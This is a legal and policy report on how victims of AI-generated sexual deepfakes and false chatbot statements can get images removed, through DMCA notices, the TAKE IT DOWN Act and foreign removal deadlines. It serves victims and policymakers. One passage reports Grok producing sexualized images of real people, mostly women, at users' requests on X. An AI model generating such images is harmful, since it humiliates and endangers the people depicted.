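# Redress for People Harmed by AI-Generated Content: Complaints, Removal and Escalation

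## Who is harmed, and which companies can act

Redress for AI-generated content covers the ways people can respond when a generative model's output harms them, for example a fake nude image, a cloned voice or a chatbot's false statement about a named person. A redress channel, such as a reporting form on a social network, a copyright notice or a lawsuit, lets a harmed person complain, get a decision and obtain a remedy. The complainant need not be a customer of the company she complains to, and often has never heard of it.

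Most of the research concerns nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), which are sexual or nude images of a person, real or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Such an image is a sexual deepfake if it was generated or altered with AI.

### One case and seven parties

The following case is invented but typical. Elena teaches at a primary school whose website shows her portrait. One Monday evening a former colleague runs the portrait through a nudifier, an app that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, and at nine o'clock posts the result on a social network from an anonymous account. On Tuesday a stranger copies the image to a forum and adds Elena's full name. A search engine indexes the forum page, so on Thursday a parent who looks up the new teacher finds it near the top of the results and tells her. Elena reports the post to the social network at eight that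 evening. The network deletes it at two on Saturday afternoon, but the forum never answers.

Seven parties could do something for Elena, and none of them controls the whole problem.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| The person who prompted the model | The source photo, the outputs, the account that posted them | Copies that other people have made |
| The model developer, a company that trains a generative model and offers it as a service or releases its weights | Training data, filters and refusals, accounts on its own service | Files on other companies' sites; models that people have already downloaded |
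| The app built on the model | Uploaded photos, outputs, user accounts, payment records | Images that users have saved; other apps that run on the same model |
| The host, a site or app that stores and shows what users upload | The post, the uploader's account, the access logs | Copies on other hosts |
| The search engine | Whether a page turns up under Elena's name; dropping it is called de-indexing | The page itself |
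| The hash bank, a shared database of short codes computed from known images | The list against which member companies check uploads | Companies that do not take part; newly generated images |
| The regulator | Investigations, orders and fines | Companies outside its jurisdiction, and usually the single file |

The model developer looks like the obvious place to start, since nothing else in the case happens without the act of generation. But Elena cannot tell which developer to write to. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew on more than a hundred sources, among them academic papers, news investigations and laws, to map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images. They arrived at 11 categories in five roles:

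- creation: training datasets, models, and the interfaces through which people use the models
- distribution: the sites and channels that carry the images
- discovery: deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores
- infrastructure: platforms where developers share code and models, and providers of hosting, domain names and log-in services
- monetization: payment processors

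Nobody appears to have studied the link between models and interfaces. Nudifier sites advertise that they use generative AI but do not name the model.

Correctly guessing which model was used may not help, because anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes nearly 200 nudifying programs that rest on open-source face-swapping models. Some were written only for this purpose, by people who are unlikely to welcome a complaint. General-purpose open-weight image models are also adapted to make deepfakes. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 deepfake variants of two such models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on sharing platforms, most of them sexual.

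A developer that runs the model on its own computers has far more power, because it can refuse requests, block outputs and close accounts. But it has to monitor every product that uses the model. The same model can run in a chatbot, a website and a phone app, and restricting the chatbot leaves the other two open, as journalists found with xAI's Grok in January 2026.

Victims are unlikely to think of some of the companies that are best able to act. In an audit of 85 nudifier sites cited by Ding and colleagues, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's log-in service worked on 53. MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider it did not name withdrew its service.

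US law mostly does not regulate these points of intervention. Of the 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes that Ding and colleagues read, five explicitly address technology companies or tools. The great majority target the individuals who create, solicit or spread the images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act does impose duties on companies, but only on those that host content.

### What a remedy has to reach

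The social network can find and delete the file containing Elena's image. A good reporting form and a quick moderator would be enough if the harm were limited to that file.

Her likeness is harder to protect. The portrait is still on the school's website and the nudifier still works, so the former colleague can produce another image in minutes. It will be a new file, and the hash of the old one may not match it. Deleting images one by one does not prevent this. Ding and Suresh object to purely reactive measures because they don't stop new images from being made and they leave the work of removal to the victims, many of whom lack the money, time or strength for it. Only a party that controls generation, the app or the model developer, can prevent the next image. Cloned voices pose the same problem, since a few recordings are enough to generate any number of new sentences.

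A chatbot's false statement may not exist as a stored file. Suppose a chatbot tells people that Elena lost an earlier job for misconduct. The system writes a new answer for each user, in different words, and may not repeat the claim every time. Elena sees only the answers to her own questions. There is no post for a host to delete, so the remedy has to change what the system produces from now on, and she can't easily check whether it has. If a user posts a screenshot of the claim, there is also a file for a host to remove.

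These differences also determine whether a correction or a label helps. A correction directly addresses the harm of a false statement, and a "synthetic" label on a cloned voice can prevent a fraud. But a sexual deepfake still humiliates the person it shows when every viewer knows it is fake. Ding and Suresh note that many nudifying tools already stamp their outputs as fake, and they cite research by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make people regard them as less wrong. A developer therefore does not remedy the harm to Elena by pointing to its watermark.

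### How common sexual deepfakes are, and whom they target

About 7% of adults in Australia, Britain and the United States have experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). RMIT University in Melbourne led the survey of more than 7,200 people. The figure includes threats to release an image as well as making and sharing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. Some of the gap may be real growth, but nobody can say how much because the earlier survey used a narrower question and covered a different set of countries.

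The best numbers on children come from household surveys in 11 countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within the past year. In some of the countries, this happened to one child in 25.

The evidence on whom the abuse targets is mixed, but studies that count images find mostly women. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations on X in which Grok had generated an image. In 1,526 of them, Grok produced a sexualized picture of a real person at a user's request, and 80.9% of the people targeted looked feminine. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) found that among members of the EU's national parliaments, one woman in 14 had some association with deepfake pornography, compared with one man in 500.

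Yet in the RMIT survey men reported the abuse more than twice as often as women (10.2% against 3.8%), though women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports on a national survey of 1,894 Australian adolescents. AI played a part in 26% of the cases in which someone had shared a sexual image of the respondent without consent, and the share was higher for boys (37.5%) than for girls (19.7%). Because more girls than boys were victims of such sharing, the rates among all adolescents are nearly equal, at roughly 1.9% of boys and 1.5% of girls. These figures are based on perhaps 50 boys and 70 girls whose images were shared.

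Both kinds of evidence could be right. Surveys pick up private threats and messages that a count of public images misses, and men may get more of those. Surveys also miss victims who have not yet found out. When designing a complaint channel, it is safest to assume that many complainants will be men and boys, and that many will have no public role. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but this figure is imprecise because the model that assigned the roles was right only about half the time.

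### From creation to reappearance

A case like Elena's goes through creation, posting, discovery, complaint, decision, removal and, too often, reappearance. Creation and posting can happen at the same time. Making and sharing a sexual deepfake used to take four separate steps (get a tool, get a photo, generate the image, distribute it), but Fontana and colleagues point out that a chatbot that replies in public combines them into a single act.

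Removal time can be measured from the complaint or from the upload, and confusing the two makes a slow process look fast. Legal deadlines limit the time from complaint to removal (notice-to-removal time), which was 42 hours for Elena's post on the social network. The time from upload to removal (posting-to-removal time) determines how many people see the image, and in her case it was 113 hours. The network would have met a 48-hour deadline even though it showed the picture for nearly five days.

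Most of the lost time, 71 hours, passed before she complained, so faster moderation would not have shortened it. The person shown in a sexual deepfake had no part in making it and may not know it exists. According to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), one of the main failures of the current EU rules is that they depend on victims to find and report the images.

Many people who know about the abuse never report it. In the Australian survey, which also covered sexual solicitation by adults and abuse that did not involve AI, 35.4% of the young victims had told no other person. More had told an AI chatbot (18.7%) than an authority such as the police, a teacher or a reporting line (13.2%). The reporting form can also be an obstacle. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers played the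 part of victims and tried to report nonconsensual pornography. Even they ran into difficulties and felt a kind of blank-page anxiety about describing the abuse.

A moderator then has to decide whether the report is valid. For a sexual image of a child, the moderator need not ask about consent, because the image is illegal in any case. An adult has to state that she did not consent, and the moderator has to judge whether the picture shows her and whether it counts as intimate. These questions can be difficult even for careful people with time. When three of the researchers behind the Grok study independently judged the same 200 conversations, their agreement was about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the original and edited versions showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate.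 A host can shorten the victim's wait by hiding the image while it decides. A provisional restriction can also block the generation of more images of the person.

Each removal covers only one copy on one host. Elena needs to file a separate complaint, with its own deadline, for the copy that has been on the forum since Tuesday. The tools used to make these images can also reappear after they are removed. After Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform, Hugging Face.

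### What victims may want

Most channels offer removal and little else. UN Women's *When justice fails* tells of a woman whose doctored images spread while she slept and who waited days for the platforms to respond. She wonders whom to report to, whether anyone will believe her and whether the people responsible will face consequences. Deleting the file answers none of that. A victim may want any of the following:

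- removal of the image from every host that shows it, and of the pages from search results under her name
- a stop to further generation, from the app or the model developer
- a correction, mainly where the harm lies in a false statement or in words that she never spoke
- preserved evidence: the file itself, the time of upload, the account data and, if the app kept them, the prompt and the source photo
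- the perpetrator's identity
- compensation, which in practice means a court or a settlement
- an explanation of how the system came to produce the image, and of why the company acted or declined to

Some of these remedies conflict. A host that deletes the post and the account within the hour may also destroy the only proof of who uploaded the image, and the person harmed cannot get compensation from the perpetrator without knowing who that is. A good process therefore copies the upload record before removing the image.

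Victims often have a fair idea of who is responsible. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that image-based sexual abuse in general is most commonly committed by current or former partners, and otherwise by friends, relatives, coworkers or strangers. Perpetrators are not especially rare. In a survey reported in PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, 3.2% of participants admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed American teenagers and found that 8% had made AI-generated sexual content of some kind. Among those who had made it or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew.

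Elena may well suspect her former colleague, but suspicion is not enough for a court. The nudifier company's upload records, if it keeps any, could confirm her suspicion, but she can't tell from the image which company to ask.

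## Copyright notices as a way to remove images

Elena may be able to use copyright law to get the picture removed even if she never learns who made it. Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 lets the copyright owner of a photo get copies taken off a website by sending a short notice, without going to court. Congress had films, music and books in mind, but victims of intimate image abuse use it too, largely because no federal law required hosts to remove such images of adults until the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

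### The procedure, step by step

Section 512 protects a host from paying damages for its users' copyright infringements, on condition that it cooperates with copyright owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain". The host does not have to search its site for infringing files, but it does have to act on notices:

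1. **Notice.** The owner or an agent sends a signed notice that identifies the original photo and the location of the copy. It includes contact details and a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The sender also states that the notice is accurate, but the penalty for perjury covers only the claim to act for the owner.
2. **Removal.** The host must remove the file "expeditiously". The statute gives no number of hours; Terms.Law's *DMCA Takedown Counter Notice Demand Letters* (2025) puts the usual time at 24 to 72.
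3. **Notification.** The host tells the uploader about the removal.
4. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can swear that the removal was a mistake. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, this requires a name, address and telephone number, and consent to be sued in a US federal court.
5. **Restoration.** The host forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and puts the file back after 10 to 14 business days, unless she has sued by then.

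A counter-notice therefore leaves the complainant to choose between suing and seeing the image return. YouTube reports that fewer than 1% of the counter-notices from the second half of 2023 led to a lawsuit. YouTube may also accept a complaint to the Copyright Claims Board, a cheaper tribunal for small claims. However, an anonymous uploader has to give up anonymity to use the procedure. If Elena's former colleague sent an honest counter-notice, Elena would learn who posted the picture. A host can also decline to restore the image. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) notes that many hosts reserve this right in their terms of service.

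Hosts must also have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The statute doesn't define "repeat", so practice varies. Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and notice senders. One host suspended posting rights at the second notice, while YouTube closed accounts after three.

Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damage. In practice the rule has been weak. *Judge Awards WordPress Owner Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015) describes the first award of money for a false notice, in 2014, sixteen years after the law passed. A sender who makes an honest mistake is not liable. Urban and colleagues proposed a lower standard of proof, higher penalties, and an oath that covers the whole claim.

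### Why hosts obey

Hosts comply with copyright notices because the damages for infringement could ruin them. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A site with a thousand infringing photos could owe up to $150 million.

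A privacy complaint did not carry the legal threat of a copyright notice, because Section 230, a US statute, shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of complaint on X. The platform removed every image they reported as copyright infringement and none that they reported as nonconsensual nudity.

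In March 2026 the Supreme Court reduced the threat of liability. Music companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices about illegal downloads. The Court reversed the verdict, holding that a company is liable for contributing to other people's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing about it is not enough. A company that profits directly from infringement it could have stopped can still be liable under a separate doctrine.

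Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026) reads the decision as covering social media too. The law firm also quotes Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning made the DMCA's immunity obsolete, because hosts would have no reason to earn protection from a liability they no longer face. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* expects most companies to keep following the DMCA's procedure as extra protection.

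The limited early numbers fit that prediction. Microsoft accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses that copyright owners asked its search engine Bing to drop between January and June 2026, a period that includes the three months after the ruling. But the figure excludes defective requests and all of Bing's image search, so it is weak evidence of how a social network will treat one woman's photo.

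### Who owns the picture

Copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it. *X Marks the Spot*, an essay from the Canadian internet law clinic CIPPIC, explains that a woman can therefore send a copyright notice for a selfie. She almost never owns the copyright in a picture taken by a partner, a friend or a stranger, even if the stranger took it secretly up her skirt. The photographer can transfer the copyright to her or authorize her to send the notice. If an ex-partner took the picture and then posted it, she would have to ask her abuser to do this.

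People still try to remove images this way. Urban and colleagues examined copyright requests to Google's image search and found that, excluding those from one extremely prolific sender, 6.1% came from the person in the photo. A few of those photos may have been selfies.

Either the school or the photographer who took the portrait on its website owns the copyright. Elena could ask the owner to send the notice, which would also keep her address off it.

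### Deepfakes and derivative works

The harder question is whether the owner of the portrait owns anything in the fake. Copyright includes the right to adapt a work, so a new picture based on an old one (a derivative work) can infringe even though it is not an exact copy. What the law protects in a photo is the photographer's contribution, such as the angle, the lighting and the composition. Nobody holds copyright in a face. The claim therefore gets weaker as less of the original photo survives, and the method of making the fake matters a good deal. Suppose that the victim took the source photo herself:

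| What the perpetrator did | What survives of her selfie | Her copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| Used a nudifier that replaced the clothing | Usually the face, pose, background and lighting | Good |
| Put her face into an existing pornographic video | Her features, and little of the composition | Doubtful; the video's owner may have a better one |
| Trained a model on her selfies and generated new scenes | Perhaps nothing recognizable from any single photo | Weak against the new image, though the training involved copying |
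| Generated her likeness from a text prompt alone | Nothing | None |

Even in the first row, the uploader could plead fair use, the US exception for purposes such as criticism and parody. A federal appeals court has held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice. The defense looks weak for a fake nude of a teacher but more plausible for a crude satire of a politician.

Another obstacle is that the notice has to identify the original work, and X asks for a link to it. A victim may have hundreds of selfies online and not know which one the perpetrator used. If the original was a private picture, there may be no link to give.

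Hosts rarely examine the legal claim behind a copyright notice. WILMap's *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016) points out that most of the smaller hosts Urban and colleagues interviewed take material down even when they doubt the claim. In their audit of X, Qiwei and colleagues sent 25 copyright notices in the names of women they had invented, with invented addresses, and X acted on all of them. A notice about a deepfake may therefore well succeed even when the legal claim is shaky. A victim who honestly believes that the fake was made from her selfie is not making a knowing misrepresentation, but she takes a legal risk if she signs a notice claiming copyright in a photo she knows her ex-husband took.

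### What it costs the complainant

When someone files a copyright notice, X passes their full name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image. X's nudity form requires an official ID but no street address. Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com, also sends the site owner a copy of the original complaint when it removes something. The uploader in Elena's case already knows her name and workplace, and a copyright notice could also reveal her home address. Someone who has moved away from a violent partner may decide not to file for that reason.

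One host told Urban and colleagues that allegedly abusive ex-husbands had filed copyright complaints against pictures their ex-wives had posted, to make the women send counter-notices that would reveal where they now lived. The host suggested a proxy service that would let users contest a claim, and accept legal responsibility if they lost, without revealing their identity to the person who filed it. Victims can get some of that protection by hiring a lawyer or a removal service as their agent, but Qiwei and colleagues note that many cannot afford one.

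Writing the notice also takes some skill. In a trial run before the audit, X did not act on a short copyright message and asked for more information. Each notice applies only to the post it identifies. When one account had posted the same picture twice, reporting one post left the other online.

CIPPIC objects that nothing happens to the perpetrator after a copyright removal. That is slightly overstated, since X temporarily suspended all five accounts that Qiwei and colleagues reported for copyright infringement. But X suspended them for copying a photo, and neither X nor anyone else had determined that abuse occurred.

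### Mistaken and abusive notices

Removing material before checking the claim against it invites misuse. In the classic study of this problem, Urban and colleagues drew samples from more than 108 million removal requests made over six months and had law graduates check them by hand. Most of the requests were sent to Google's web search by automated systems on behalf of the entertainment industry. Nearly 30% were questionable. In about 4%, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, and 7% raised a possible fair use defense.

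The requests to Google's image search were much worse, with seven in ten questionable. They also resemble a victim's complaint more closely, because individuals and small businesses sent most of them. More than half of the sample came from one woman in Sweden, whom the researchers call Ella Miller. She was in a dispute over modeling photographs of herself and was trying to remove forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. None of her requests was a valid copyright complaint. Without them, the questionable share is still 36.8%.

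Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample consists mainly of notices to Google, so the results cannot represent all notices. This objection is fair. "Questionable" is also a looser category than "wrong", because the reviewers could not carry out a full fair use analysis. Google helped fund the study but, according to the researchers, had no say over the methods or the results.

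Newer figures come from the companies themselves. In the second half of 2023, YouTube judged 6.2% of the removal requests made through its public form to be abusive and another 6.5% invalid. Abuse was practically zero among large rights holders with access to a restricted form. The abusive share on the public form was still above 6% in 2025, according to a TorrentFreak article reposted on chat.macaw.me. Automattic received 2,016 copyright notices for WordPress.com in the second half of 2024. It rejected 75% as incomplete and 8% as abusive, and removed material in response to 16%. These rates are hard to compare because each company decides for itself which notices are careless and which are malicious.

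Automation has greatly increased the number of useless notices. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports more than five billion removal requests to Google Search in 2025, many of them for pages that Google had never indexed. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) criticizes AI-generated mass notices, citing one company, Enforcity, whose 838 reports in six months were all unusable. The main effect on victims is probably indirect. Hosts told Urban and colleagues that they check notices from individuals more closely than those from professional senders, so a victim's first notice gets more scrutiny than an automated one.

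Wrongful removals can take a long time to reverse. Helsinki Times (2026) reported in October that false notices had kept some of its articles out of Google's results for months while its counter-notices waited in a queue. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a case in which a story about a search-marketing firm came back quickly after a bogus notice. Wrongful removals can also happen without bad faith. Lumen, a public archive of removal requests, describes an ordinary notice from an OnlyFans performer that also removed unrelated science pages from search results.

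Very few people file a counter-notice, the remedy that Congress provided. Automattic received six in the second half of 2024. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* lists four counter-notices and appeals for the first half of 2025, compared with 54,357 copyright reports that the company acted on. Hosts told Urban and colleagues that users do not know the law and are afraid of being sued, so the low numbers may not mean that nearly all removals are correct. The rate was higher on YouTube, where 7.5% of removals through the public form led to a counter-notice. YouTube forwarded only about a fifth of all the counter-notices it received, because most were legally incomplete or did not explain the uploader's right to the material.

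### Should copyright protect sexual privacy?

Legal scholars disagree about whether victims should use copyright law to remove images. According to Qiwei and colleagues, supporters value copyright notices because they fill gaps left by other reporting routes. Opponents argue that copyright exists to encourage creative work and protect the income from it, and that using it to protect sexual privacy would "distort the intellectual property system".

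If a victim's only alternative is a nudity form that the host ignores, it's hard to tell her not to send a copyright notice just because copyright law wasn't meant for this. Copyright notices are much less attractive as a permanent arrangement, because whether a woman can get an image removed then depends on whether she took it herself. This rule can even favor the abuser, who may be able to say truthfully in a counter-notice that he owns the picture. Generative AI adds to the problem, because a victim has nothing to claim when a fake copies no particular photo.

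Some evidence also supports the opponents' worry about free speech. Urban and colleagues thought Miller's complaints might deserve sympathy, but she mostly tried to remove other people's writing about her. Someone with a real grievance can do a lot of damage to third parties by using the wrong legal tool.

CIPPIC proposes keeping the DMCA's removal procedure but basing it on data protection rights instead of copyright, so that the person in a picture could send the notice. European data protection law treats a picture of a person as that person's data, whoever took it, but has no removal procedure as quick as the DMCA's. The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes an approach similar to CIPPIC's, with consent as the test instead of authorship.

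## Legal deadlines for removing intimate images

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives a host 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown in it demands removal, whoever took the picture and whether or not it is genuine. India allows two hours, and the European Union has no fixed limit. The effect of each deadline also depends on what counts as a proper complaint, when the clock starts and which copies the host has to find.

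The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes two main changes the US Act makes to federal law. The Act makes publishing such images a crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. It also requires platforms to run a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had one year to comply.

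### Which services and images the US Act covers

A "covered platform" is a website, app or other online service that is open to the public. It must also either primarily provide a forum for user content, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio, or publish nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The second condition is aimed at sites that select such images themselves and could otherwise claim to host no user content.

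The Act exempts broadband providers and email. It also exempts services that mainly show content they have chosen themselves, where chat or comments only accompany that content. A newspaper with a comment section would normally be exempt, but a site that regularly publishes nonconsensual intimate images would not.

The social network and the forum in Elena's case both fall under the Act, but many other services are hard to classify because Congress did not define "primarily". ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists collaboration tools and hosting services among those the FTC could include. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan conclude in *TAKE IT DOWN Act* that the test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else may still have to comply for one product. A search engine fits the definition poorly because it mostly links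 to other people's sites. How far the Act covers chatbots that generate images is also unsettled.

Private messaging is harder still. The definition expressly includes messages, and the exemption for email doesn't extend to messaging apps. But if an app encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, the company cannot search them for copies.

The Act covers fewer images than many victims would expect. It borrows its definition of an intimate image from an older federal statute, which requires the image to show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or sexual conduct. Elena would probably have no claim under the Act if the former colleague had generated a picture of her in her underwear, however humiliating it was.

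It is unclear whether the removal rules cover obvious fakes. For the criminal ban, the Act defines a "digital forgery" as an image that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. The removal rules do not use this term. They apply to any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person, so Elena could argue that the host must also remove a fake with a visible "AI-generated" stamp. The host could reply that FTC guidance describes the Act as covering real images and digital forgeries, and that a stamped picture is neither. The question matters in practice because many nudifying tools stamp their outputs.

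### What the victim sends

A removal request must be in writing and contain four things:

- a physical or electronic signature of the person shown, or of someone authorized to act for her
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform to determine this
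- contact information

Elena could meet these requirements in a few lines. She would link to the post, say that it shows a fake nude made from her staff portrait and that she never agreed to its publication, and add her name and email address. She does not need to know who made the picture or which model generated it.

A removal request under the Act is easier and safer for the sender than a copyright notice. The sender doesn't have to own the copyright, identify the source photo or give a street address, and the Act doesn't require the platform to pass the sender's details to the uploader. However, the Act has no equivalent of the copyright rule that makes senders liable for knowing misrepresentations, and it gives the uploader no appeal.

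Platforms must explain the process in plain language and in a conspicuous place. FTC guidance also advises them to put a reporting option directly on the photo or video and to make it easy to use without an account. This advice matters to Elena, who has no account on the forum. The agency also recommends that platforms give each request an identifying number and tell the sender whether they removed the image and, if not, why. These recommendations are not in the statute, so a platform could satisfy the text of the Act by deleting the picture without ever answering the person who complained.

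### What the platform has to do

The platform must remove the image "as soon as possible" and no later than 48 hours after receiving a valid request. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify and remove known identical copies, but only on its own service.

The FTC interprets the duty to find copies strictly, telling platforms in its guidance that victims do not have to report duplicates and that the 48-hour limit applies to duplicates too. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the meaning of "reasonable efforts" as still uncertain. The FTC only recommends technical measures such as hashing to catch later uploads of the same picture. If a user reposts the image a month after its removal, the victim's safest course is to send a new request.

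A platform is immune from claims over removing an image, even one that turns out to be lawful, if it acts in good faith on facts or circumstances that make the unlawful publication apparent. ZwillGen points out that this makes the protection weaker in difficult cases, such as when the two people disagree about consent.

Even so, the incentives favor removal. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation if a platform leaves up an image it should have removed, but the Act does not penalize removing a lawful one. Under the general law on FTC penalties, each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation, so leaving one image online for 30 days past the deadline could cost about $1.6 million. That is a theoretical maximum, because the Act penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply" and a court would consider the platform's conduct and ability to pay.

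The money goes to the government. The removal part of the Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform for damages or a way to get an official decision about their own images. The FTC can enforce the Act against nonprofit organizations, which are normally outside its jurisdiction. This closes a gap, since a volunteer-run forum can do as much damage as a commercial one.

### Enforcement since May 2026

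The FTC began with letters from its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to 15 companies in the week before the deadline. The recipients included Meta, X, TikTok, Reddit, Discord and the dating company Match Group. The FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* contains much the same advice as the business guidance and no accusations against the recipients.

On 20 May, one day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) announced warnings to 12 companies that offer nudifying tools and appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. In the warning, which it published as a template, the FTC (2026) asks each company to contact it within 48 hours about its plan to comply, and says it has not formally determined that anyone broke the law. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), the FTC did not publicly name the sites, so outsiders can't easily check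 whether they have changed anything.

These warnings rest on a broad reading of the Act. A nudifier that returns the image only to the person who uploaded the photo does not look much like a forum for user content. The FTC would have to show that the site met one of the two conditions, for instance because it displayed users' results in a gallery.

Victims can report a platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. They must first ask the platform to remove the image and wait 48 hours, according to an FTC video. In the report, they name the platform, say where the image is and describe what happened when they asked for its removal. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. People can also report a platform whose removal process is missing or broken.

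As of early December 2026, no FTC case against a platform under the removal rules appears to be public. The agency's most recent visible steps were educational. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). Half a year is a short time for an agency that investigates confidentially before it sues, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that platforms are complying. It also means that nobody has yet tested the rules' unclear terms in court.

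Prosecutors have moved faster with the criminal part of the Act. Mondaq reports a first conviction, a further criminal case and the seizure of two domain names. The Justice Department seized the domains in June 2026 from websites that had allegedly published AI-generated intimate images. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), published by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, presents the seizures as proof that the government is enforcing the Act. That is true of the criminal ban, but the seizures don't show whether an ordinary social network acts on a removal request within 48 hours.

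### Deadlines in other countries

| Regime | What starts the clock | Time limit | Images covered | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A valid request reaches the platform | 48 hours | Nude or sexual images, real or fake | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| United Kingdom (enacted, probably not in force) | A report reaches the host or search service | 48 hours | Intimate images shared without consent, real or fake | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue; blocking |
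| European Union | A sufficiently clear notice reaches the host | None; the host must act "expeditiously" | Anything illegal under EU or national law | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia | The regulator sends a removal notice | 24 hours, unless the regulator allows longer | Intimate images shared without consent, real or fake | A$825,000 for a company at the 2025 rate |
| India | A complaint reaches the host | 2 hours | Nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including altered images | Loss of immunity for users' content |
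| South Korea | A report or deletion request reaches the host | "Without delay" | Illegal sexual recordings and sexual deepfakes | Up to 3% of sales |

#### United Kingdom

The UK duty is part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. The duty applies to hosts and to search services, which must stop showing a reported image in their results. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) sets out what a report contains: a declaration that the content is an intimate image shared without consent, a declaration that the sender is the person shown or acts on their behalf, enough information to identify the content, and contact details. Ministers can add further requirements by regulation, such as particular evidence if people misuse the process.

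These elements closely resemble the American ones, but the legal duty is different. The clause recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) requires companies to use "proportionate systems and processes designed to take down" the reported content. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, would therefore ask whether the company had a process that could reliably meet the deadline. A single missed image would be evidence of a bad process but not necessarily a breach.

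UK sanctions are much heavier than those in the United States. Companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, or a ban from the UK, according to UKTN's *New law requires tech firms to take down non consensual images* (2026). A company that disobeys a formal Ofcom order to remove an image commits a crime. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes powers to appoint "trusted flaggers", who could report images with some authority, and to create a register of intimate images that companies would have to block. The government wants several platforms to remove an image after a victim reports it once.

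The 48-hour duty is probably not in force yet. By default, provisions of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act start on a day that the government sets by regulation. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) places the duty in section 100, and ministers do not appear to have announced a start date for it. At the end of August, the official text of the Act still marked other online provisions, such as the ban on generators of child abuse images, as "prospective". Osborne Clarke and other law firms describe the duty in the present tense, so readers can easily assume that it already applies. Victims can cite the 48-hour limit in a complaint, but they should not count on Ofcom to enforce it.

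#### European Union

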